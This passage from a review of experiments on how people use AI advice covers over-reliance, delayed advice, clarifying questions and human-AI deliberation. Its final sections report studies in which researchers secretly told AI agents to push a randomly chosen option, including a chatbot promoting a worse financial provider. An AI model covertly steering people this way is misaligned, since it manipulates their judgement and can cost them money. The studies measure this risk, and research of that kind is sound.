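The timing of the answers makes it doubtful that the recommendation caused this improvement. Most participants gave their final answers before the account ended, when no recommendation had yet appeared. Of these early answers, 64% were correct in the cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% in the cases with only a summary, although participants had seen the same kind of information in both up to that point. The gap may be due to chance, or participants who expected a recommendation may have waited for it on harder cases. Among later answers, 68% and 65%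 were correct. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong also had no significant effect on accuracy.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, larger experiment, which involved 228 US critical care physicians and six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid to give or remove and how much of a drug to use to raise blood pressure. The AI recommended one treatment, listed two or three to consider, or listed up to three to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

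| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No form of advice differed significantly from having no AI, although the single recommendation came closest. The single recommendation's results are surprising because the recommendations were poor, and Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less directive formats to protect physicians from bad advice.

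The physicians only partly resisted the bad recommendations. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they worked alone. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose treatments with slightly more or less fluid or medication than the AI recommended, and these were often optimal.

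Sivaraman and colleagues think that a questionable recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient and improve on the advice. A few participants did report thinking harder because of the AI. But the best treatments in these cases may just have happened to be close to the poor recommendations. A physician who moved only part of the way towards the AI's answer could then have reached a good treatment without noticing what was wrong with the advice. With only six cases, the experiment can't rule this out.

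It also did not test evaluative AI as Miller describes it, because the options came without evidence for and against each one. As with the ranked diagnoses in the radiology experiment, physicians had several possibilities and little help choosing between them. One complained of getting "opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 said they would prefer advice on what to do over advice on what to avoid. In an earlier study of sepsis treatment, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians valued AI information more when it addressed the right part of the decision and added to what they already knew.

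For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues studied AI in everyday clinical work by following a Norwegian hospital project for 18 months. The AI estimated a baby's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. At first, clinicians saw only the overall risk. When the AI put one baby's risk at 1%, a clinician who was slightly worried about that baby asked to see what the model had detected. The developers then added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second part of the video, so clinicians could replay the parts the model rated as high-risk.

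For another baby, the graph pointed to the last 30 seconds of the video. The clinicians watched them again and found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself. In a later case, the AI gave a risk of 76% when the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them watched the video again and assessed the baby further. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the condition, but decided to monitor the baby more closely.

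Sporsem and colleagues call the graph evaluative because it let clinicians compare the prediction with their own judgement. But the system still gave its prediction, so the study doesn't show that withholding one is useful. The study covered only nine babies, and clinicians saw each prediction after they had decided on treatment. They had something specific to check in the graph, but nobody measured whether checking it made their assessments more accurate.

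## Does it help to slow the decision down?

An AI system can give a doctor the same advice as soon as she opens a scan, after a thirty-second wait, or only after she has entered her own diagnosis. If the advice doesn't change, any difference in her decisions must come from the order of events or the time she had to think.

### Three ways to make people think first

Doctors already had ways to interrupt snap judgements, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the same idea, cognitive forcing, to AI advice. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested four replacements and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour match for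 each. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

Some participants saw this advice immediately, with or without the AI's confidence in it. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs:

- They gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
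- They waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to replace, and how often they chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong. It combines the three forcing designs.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
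| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance and more than tripled how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong about a meal. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

The first two rows of the table suggest why. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. For the other meals, the rows imply that people were correct about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with cognitive forcing. This 5-point loss nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on the meals where the AI was wrong. At these rates, cognitive forcing would help only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. For the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, the same calculation puts that threshold at about 56%. Both thresholds are rough, because the overall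 differences could easily have been due to chance.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether the first answer, the button or the wait had the largest effect.

### What it cost and who benefited

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they did not report significantly less trust in the forcing designs or significantly less willingness to use them. However, higher trust and liking was associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. But people who trust an AI more may follow it more, so this correlation doesn't show that a design has to be unpopular to be effective.

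They did not list decision time among their measures. A 30-second wait on each of forty scans would add 20 minutes if the doctor did nothing useful in the meantime.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by Need for Cognition, a trait describing how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. With cognitive forcing, people high in this trait followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 57% of the time instead of 77%. For people low in it, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing mainly benefited people who already enjoy thinking, and warn that it could widen the gap between the two groups.

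The evidence that the high group benefited more is mixed. When the AI was wrong, correct choices of ingredient rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The groups differed more on the complete decision, where success rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. The high group seemed to benefit most but liked cognitive forcing less than immediate advice, while the low group liked both about equally.

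### More time after seeing the advice

A person can also have extra time once the AI's answer is on the screen. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this as a remedy for anchoring, which they attribute to the time and effort it takes to move away from the AI's answer. For a question with two possible answers, their model is:

final odds = (evidence in the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

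An unbiased person has an exponent of 1 for each term. Anchoring means β is greater than 1, so the person gives the AI's answer too much weight. Suppose the prior odds are even, a student's record favors failing by 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction favors passing by 3 to 1. An unbiased person is undecided. If β is 1.5, the AI's prediction counts for about 5.2 to 1, and the person predicts a pass.

Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The workers first practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view, spending a fixed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction.

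The workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the fitted trend, the rejection rate rose by about one percentage point per extra second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8).

People disagreed with the AI about the other 28 students only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The AI's overall accuracy of 58.3% on the 36 students implies that it was wrong about seven of these 28. Extra time therefore helped people reject the mistakes that researchers had planted in cases of medium difficulty, but probably did little to help them catch the AI's own mistakes. A second experiment gave people more time when the AI was unsure, but overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time.

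### Waiting without thinking

Extra time can help only if people use it to think about the decision. A doctor waiting for advice about a scan can look at it for a shadow. Someone who has asked a chatbot about a strange noise in her car may have nothing to examine while the answer loads, and may not know enough to work out the cause herself.

A 2019 study of a slow algorithm by Park and colleagues is usually cited as the precedent for making people wait. According to Rastogi and colleagues, the delay made people deliberate longer before they saw the prediction. Buçinca and colleagues cite work on a slow algorithm as evidence that delaying a recommendation can by itself improve decisions, and they based their own 30-second wait on it. They expected people to form an answer during the wait and then check it against the AI's explanation, but their results do not show how many people did.

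Participants would probably have taken this wait for ordinary system delay. The message about processing could also have changed their opinion of the AI, for example by suggesting that it was working carefully. An experiment could separate these effects by giving everyone the same delay and varying whether they can see the case while they wait. It could also vary the explanation for the delay. Without such a comparison, the results for deliberate waits are weak evidence about chatbots that happen to respond slowly.

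Spending more time on a case may not be enough. In research on clinical annotation by Levy and colleagues, people spent longer on cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong but were still less accurate on them than on cases where it was right (summarised in Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*).

### AI-first and human-first advice against the clock

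Asking people for a first answer gets them to engage with a case more reliably than asking them to wait, but giving one takes time they may not have. Swaroop and colleagues studied this with logic puzzles in which people played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules, and participants had to work out the best medicine. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

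The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a short explanation. Some participants saw this advice with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with a clock on the screen in every other shift. After working against the clock once, people tended to keep up their faster pace when it disappeared, which made it harder to compare shifts with and without the clock. In the second experiment, 316 people worked a single 20-minute shift, either with a clock throughout or without one. The clock showed the time left in the shift and a recommended limit of 60 seconds for each alien, which people could exceed.

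| Second experiment | Average score | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, no AI | 0.66 | 86 | |
| No clock, AI-first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No clock, human-first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Clock, no AI | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Clock, AI-first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Clock, human-first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, AI-first and human-first advice did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per alien and over-relied on it more, but scored about the same.

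The difference in speed probably arises because a hurried person given AI-first advice can check that the recommended medicine is plausible and accept it. With human-first advice, she has to solve the puzzle before considering the recommendation. Without time pressure, people who saw the advice first took almost as long as the others, which suggests that many of them worked through the rules anyway.

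The extra over-reliance did little harm, partly because the researchers defined it as agreement with any recommendation that wasn't the best one, including inferior medicines that still earned half a point. Over-reliance was 15 percentage points higher with AI-first advice, but only on the 40% of puzzles where the AI did not recommend the best medicine, or about 6 puzzles in every 100. If people were mostly accepting inferior medicines, they would lose at most about 3 points per 100 puzzles. The same behaviour would do more harm in a hospital where every departure from the best treatment was dangerous.

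At these speeds, a person with 20 minutes would treat about 29 aliens and score about 22 points with AI-first advice, compared with about 22 aliens and about 17 points with human-first advice. AI-first advice would therefore be better for clearing a long queue, although each alien would be slightly more likely to get a poor treatment.

### People who tend to over-rely

People differed in ways the averages don't show. Swaroop and colleagues also gave one group a random mix of AI-first advice, human-first advice and no advice. They split participants into halves by how often they over-relied on the AI. On hard, timed puzzles, the half who over-relied more scored 55% with AI-first advice and 70% with human-first advice. The other half scored about the same with both and were faster with AI-first advice.

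Only the people who over-relied less achieved complementarity. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers divided people, since someone who often accepts inferior or wrong medicines will have a lower score. But over-reliance in the first half of the session predicted over-reliance in the second, and when the researchers used the first half to sort people, the difference in complementarity mostly remained in the second. This suggests a fairly stable habit, though the researchers couldn't identify it in advance because no personality measure, including Need for Cognition, predicted it significantly.

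The gain from 55% to 70% is the clearest sign in this study that AI-first advice can reduce accuracy. It comes from an exploratory analysis of half of one group on half of the puzzles, so it needs a separate test.

Time pressure may make people more likely to stick with the first answer they have, whether it is the AI's or their own. Among people who saw the AI's advice before answering, over-reliance rose from 41% to 59% when they were timed. Cao and colleagues, as summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, found that people who answered before seeing the AI's advice usually relied on it less when they had little time to revise their answers. However, Shaw and Nave found that hurried participants followed a chatbot's wrong answers no more often than others did.

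### Advice while the doctor is still asking questions

An AI can also offer advice before a doctor has gathered enough facts to form a view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a system that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. Thirteen Spanish family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly assigned each consultation to have either the system or no outside help. The doctors submitted up to three diagnoses for each patient.

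| | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the three | 62.3% | 74.6% | 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6) |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 47.8% | 57.0% | 9.2 points (−1.0 to 20.1) |
| First diagnosis matched the AI's when the AI was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% | 17.0 points (−2.7 to 36.8) |

Early advice helped doctors include the right diagnosis in their list, but they also matched the AI's errors more often. That increase could be due to chance, though the confidence interval also allows for heavy over-reliance. The row for doctors without AI gives a baseline for how often they made the same mistakes on their own.

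Consultations with the AI lasted about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for consultation length, and longer consultations were not independently more accurate. The suggestions themselves seem to have mattered more than the extra time.

The assisted doctors did much better than the unassisted doctors on the hardest quarter of cases but 7.7 points worse on the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this as tentative because they defined difficulty by how well the unassisted doctors did. If those doctors happened to do well on a case, it would count as easy, and the assisted doctors would probably look worse on it by comparison.

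No group received the same suggestions at the end of the consultation, so the study can't show whether early advice is better than late advice. The doctors without AI also weren't allowed to use reference works or other outside aids, which probably made the AI look more useful than it would in an ordinary clinic. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system, but the three family doctors who judged the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used it.

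### Advice on request or only after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested other ways to delay advice. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people sometimes saw the AI's answer with the photographs and sometimes had to press a key to see it. When the answer was optional, they asked for it on 26.5% of the pairs. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but with optional advice they did slightly worse on pairs where the AI was right, because they often made mistakes without asking. When they did ask, they were more likely to agree with the AI than when its answer appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues think that people asked when they were unsure, which would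 make them easier to persuade. So making advice optional protected people mainly when they didn't ask for it.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but could request a score for how similar the two faces were. This time, those who asked for the score were less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right. They may have asked because they already doubted the AI's answer, and a single number gave them little reason to change their minds.

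The last experiment, with 86 people, included a condition in which the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted the person's own. The table shows the number of mistakes per 100 decisions for this condition and for immediate advice.

| Mistake | Immediate advice | Advice after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no advice | | 1.9 |
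| Total | 7.7 | 6.8 |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. People who saw advice only after a disagreement were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone. Their first answers were right about 88% of the time, so the AI's corrections added about five percentage points.

This design doesn't prompt a person to look again when she and the AI make the same mistake, which happened on about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong. A hospital that used the design would have to remember that the lack of a prompt means only that the software and the doctor reached the same answer.

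Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but leads people to reject correct advice more often. This conclusion fits the first two experiments better than the last one, in which people made both kinds of error less often. Even so, they kept their first answer in 41% of the cases where the AI correctly contradicted it.

### The cost of committing first

Someone who has already reached an answer may be reluctant to give it up. Swaroop and colleagues cite medical imaging research suggesting that experts may pay less attention to advice after working through a case themselves. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study also answered first, and they rejected most of the unexplained predictions that could have corrected them.

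Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar pattern in ten existing datasets covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They estimate that when the AI disagreed with people, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong.

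In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. People missed about 14 of the 21 chances to correct a mistake and accepted fewer than 3 of the 13 wrong answers. If cognitive forcing made them a quarter less likely to switch to the AI's answer in both situations, they would lose about 1.8 right answers per 100 cases and avoid about 0.7 wrong ones, so slowing them down would make them less accurate.

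In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who saw the advice immediately followed 64% of the AI's wrong choices, so they had much more to gain from becoming more resistant to it. Before adding a delay, a designer would need to measure how often the intended users follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. The harm each error does also matters, since a border officer may prefer to reject some right advice to accept fewer false matches.

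### Keeping the two judgements separate

Berger and colleagues argue that the problem is having people decide after they see the AI's output, because they then have to tell good advice from bad. In their proposed workflow, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If the two agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

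If p is the accuracy of each person, a is the accuracy of the AI, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree on a yes-or-no question is:

p·a + p·(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person chooses correctly. For doctors who are right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 85%, the tree would be right 91% of the time. If the same doctors received the AI's advice and switched answers at the rates Berger and colleagues measured, they would be right only 83% of the time.

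Real gains are smaller because people and AI systems often get the same cases wrong. When Berger and colleagues simulated the tree with past decisions from the ten datasets, it was more accurate than AI advice in all of them, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. In disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but sided against it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. As a result, the tree was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the tree is the better choice if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time.

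The tree also depends on competent people. It did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations at detecting fake hotel reviews, a task where people working alone did little better than chance. In the datasets that allowed a comparison by skill, pairing someone with a weak second judge gave worse results than giving that person AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most experienced staff for the disagreements.

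The tree adds a second person, while the alternative is one person with advice, so some of the tree's gain may come from the extra human judgement rather than from keeping the AI's answer hidden. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At those rates, a doctor with forty scans to read would ask a colleague to examine about 9 to 20 of them.

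## Does advice improve when the AI asks about the situation and talks it through?

Making people wait for advice, or give their own answer first, changes how they use the advice but not the advice itself. If the AI lacks an important fact, extra thinking time helps only if the person notices that the fact is missing. Someone who asks a chatbot which painkiller to take for a headache may not mention that she takes blood thinners. Ibuprofen is a reasonable answer for most people, but it raises her risk of serious bleeding. She may not know that the blood thinners are relevant, so the AI would have to ask what other medicines she takes.

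A clarifying question is worth asking only if some answer would change the advice. Suppose 5 of every 100 people who ask about painkillers take blood thinners. Asking all 100 whether they do, at six seconds each, takes ten minutes and can prevent five dangerous recommendations. Asking which brand they usually buy takes just as long but wouldn't prevent any of those recommendations.

In ordinary conversation, people constantly check that they have understood each other. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Shaikh and colleagues which found that language models do this far less than people, and tend to carry on as if both sides already understood each other.

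### What gets lost between the person and the chatbot

An Oxford-led randomized trial by Bean and colleagues shows how much can be lost when people consult an AI. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants consulted one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

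On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3% when they received the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Users often didn't tell the model details of the scenario that it needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Clarifying questions can fix only the first problem, because a chatbot that asks about every symptom and then lists three possible conditions still leaves the user to pick one.

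The comparison also makes the models look a little better than they are. A written scenario already contains the important facts and little else, so a model doesn't have to work out what to ask. Interviewing a worried person who doesn't know which symptoms matter is harder than the task on which the models scored 94.9%.

### Clarifying questions can make people check less

Zheng and colleagues studied what happens after the AI has asked about a person's situation. Their 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference the participant had not yet stated. For the lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the participant had yet to say whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do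 it.

Half of the participants sent a prewritten request and got an answer of about 200 words. The other half first answered two clarifying questions, which covered two of the three parts. The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance. One of each participant's three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, a faulty answer might suggest a lock that the buyer could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by checking the answer against them.

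Participants then said which parts they wanted changed, or accepted the answer as it was.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Accepted a sound answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the answer unchanged (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
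| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, though most not by a wide margin. People who had answered questions were happier and checked less. They accepted sound answers 15 percentage points more often and faulty ones 13 points more often, so they were more willing to accept any answer but no better or worse at telling sound answers from faulty ones.

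People who had answered the AI's questions accepted a faulty answer more often when the fault lay in a part the AI had asked about (60%) than when it lay in the part it had not asked about (43%, close to the 39% for people who got no questions). They also named the fault less often when it was in a part the AI had asked about (23% against 37%). Each fault appeared equally often in both positions, so differences between the faults can't explain the gap.

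Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. A person who has discussed the installation may feel that the matter is settled, or she may see her own choice reflected in the paragraph and take this as a sign that the rest of it is right too. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the paragraphs on the parts the AI asked about always followed the person's answers. An assistant that already knew her preferences from earlier conversations could produce the same paragraph without asking, and comparing the two would show whether the asking itself makes people careless. On either explanation she makes the same mistake, because her preference for installing the lock herself has no bearing on whether it will arrive on time.

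General trust in the assistant did not differ between the groups, so a designer who monitored only trust would have missed the change in behaviour. When participants later said they had suspected a problem but had not identified it, they had kept the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had noticed nothing.

### What the experiment leaves out

These results measure a drawback of asking questions but very little of the benefit. Both groups got the same number of faulty answers, and the questions could not reduce that number. People who answered questions got their preferred option on both parts of the answer that the questions covered, while the others got options picked at random, so the first group asked for preference-based changes less often (11% of answers against 19%). This also explains some of their extra acceptance of sound answers. But the researchers designed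 each question's two options so that neither was more correct than the other. The questions therefore could not uncover a fact that decides whether advice is safe, like the one missing in the painkiller example.

At these acceptance rates, the AI's questions must prevent more than a quarter of faulty answers to outweigh the drop in checking. Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers are faulty when the AI asks nothing. People accept 39% of these, or 7.8. If asking questions reduces the number of faulty answers to 15, people accept 52% of them, which is also 7.8. If the AI asks only about preferences and this prevents no faults, people accept more faulty answers than if it had asked nothing.

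The net effect of this extra acceptance also depends on how common faulty answers are. If 10 answers in 100 are faulty, the AI's questions lead people to accept about 13 more sound answers and 1 more faulty one. That trade-off is good for someone choosing a restaurant but could be bad for someone choosing a medicine.

The experiment may understate how often people miss mistakes in daily use. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the AI's own sources. The researchers used broken requirements in the main study because so few people could find factual errors. The experiment may also overstate the problem, since nobody had to live with the apartment or the lock, and people may check advice more carefully when they are about to spend money based on it.

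Zheng and colleagues propose two ideas that they did not test. They suggest that the AI should check its answer most carefully on the matters it has asked about, since the user is least likely to check those. They also suggest following the answer with a question, such as asking the user to compare the delivery date with her deadline. This would be a form of cognitive forcing aimed at the part of the answer she is least likely to check.

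### Discussing points of disagreement

In a longer conversation, the person and the AI can argue about the decision. Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system for this and tested it on graduate admissions. A simple statistical model, trained on simulated applications, estimated how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the chance of admission. A language model, GPT-3.5, handled the conversation.

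The participant first entered her own estimate for each fact and then saw the AI's. She might think that an applicant's grades lowered the chance by 5 percentage points when the AI thought they raised it by 13. The AI pointed out the disagreement and asked for her reasons, and it could answer with figures from the data, such as where those grades stood among all applicants. Afterwards both could change their estimates. The AI did so by this rule:

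new estimate = [(1 − U) × AI's estimate + S × person's estimate] / (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the two estimates get equal weight and the AI moves from +13 to +4. With a weaker argument, where S is 0.2, it moves only to +8.5.

In the experiment, 153 people who had been admitted to US graduate programmes each judged four applicants. One group discussed each case with the AI. Another group made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and its estimate for each fact, and could then revise their prediction. A third group worked alone. The researchers chose hard cases, on which the AI was right about half the time.

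| | Explained recommendation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong decisions when the AI was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong decisions when the AI was right | 29% | 32% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after a disagreement | 51% | 23% |

People who discussed the cases with the AI were significantly more accurate than people who saw its recommendation with an explanation. People who worked without AI scored between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment does not establish that discussion is better than having no AI.

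The gain came from resisting wrong advice, so it depends on how often the AI is wrong. On a wider set of applications, the same model was right 80% of the time. If people behaved on those cases as they did on the hard ones, they would make 65% of decisions correctly with discussion and 64% with an explained recommendation. These figures are rough, because people would probably do better on easier cases with either kind of help. But most of the advantage disappears at that level of accuracy, and accepting every answer would do better than both.

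It is also unclear how much the discussion itself contributed. Both groups answered before they saw the AI's view, but only the discussion group had to put a number on every fact first. This demanding form of cognitive forcing could have made people more independent even without the conversation. A group that entered the same numbers and then saw the AI's estimates without discussion would have settled this.

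The rule for updating has a weakness too. The language model scored arguments on qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence, but a person can argue clearly for something false. About a third of the 226 statements the researchers collected in a pilot rested on personal beliefs or experience rather than the data about applicants. An AI that changes its advice in response to such arguments will often end up agreeing with the user, who may take this as confirmation. This did little harm when the AI was right only half the time, but a more accurate AI would be abandoning good advice.

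### Asking questions of the data

Conversation can also mean that the person asks questions and the AI answers. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to either a chatbot based on a language model or a dashboard with the charts and tables that factory managers normally use. Everyone completed three manufacturing tasks, each of which required combining more pieces of information than the one before.

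People using the chatbot reported less mental effort overall and finished the less demanding tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions, and people did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions. Participants' self-rated skill with data did not reliably change the results.

A likely reason is that a dashboard keeps everything in view at once, while a chatbot gives one piece at a time. A manager who wants to know yesterday's output of one machine can just ask the chatbot. If she has to weigh output, faults and delivery dates for several machines, she must remember the earlier replies or scroll back to them. She must also know what to ask, whereas a dashboard can show her a problem she hadn't thought of. Figliè and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two. Only the chatbot in their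 comparison used AI, so the results can't show how it would compare with a dashboard that also used AI.

### Does conversation inform people or steer them?

The AI in Ma and colleagues' system adjusted its views in response to good arguments and had no stake in the outcome. Other systems may favour one option from the start. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes most of AI assistants' influence on personal decisions as helpful, but warns that some of it distorts people's judgement.

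Three of the company's researchers, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested how far an AI could steer experts without misleading them. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the study in detail. The researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference (working out cause and effect from data). The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. Fifty of them worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and 11 chose to work without an AI agent.

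The task included four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers randomly picked one option and told the agent to favour it. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and drop it if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know about these instructions.

In 86% of decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured. The researchers picked that option at random, so without the agent's influence the figure would have been about 50%. The agent therefore changed roughly 36 of every 100 decisions, or about seven in ten of the 50 that would otherwise have gone the other way.

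Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. So stating a preference first only partly protected them from the agent's influence. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments to justify at least one choice, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

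The effect on the recommendation was smaller. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts supported it, compared with 36% when the agent did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037), but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between the analysts (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, so they counted only effects in the expected direction and gave lower p-values than the usual two-sided tests would. The recommendation also depended on the numerical results and a fixed threshold for whether the programme was worth its cost, which left less room for persuasion.

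The analysts with an agent took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those without. Three of the 50 with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone. These differences are weak evidence of the agent's effect, because the analysts chose their own group and those who worked alone had less experience. Even so, an adviser can be useful to people while pushing them towards its preferences.

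### When one option is plainly worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested a choice that had a right answer. Participants decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each period, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value.

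Suppose provider A charges €1 per purchase and 4% at the end, while provider B charges €2 and 2%. If the index doesn't change, someone who invests €100 each time keeps €95.04 per purchase with A (99 × 0.96) and €96.04 with B (98 × 0.98). Someone who invests €30 keeps €27.84 with A and €27.44 with B. Any change in the index multiplies both amounts equally, so B is still better for the first person and A for the second. A good adviser would need to know how much the person was investing, and an adviser who wanted to mislead either of them could do so by truthfully mentioning only one of the fees.

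Some participants had no advice. Others talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers told to promote a randomly chosen provider. When it promoted the better provider, the share of people who chose the better provider was 23.6 percentage points higher than without advice. When it promoted the worse one, that share was 29.3 points lower than without advice. At those rates, the chatbot would help people on average only if it promoted the better provider more than about 55% of the time.

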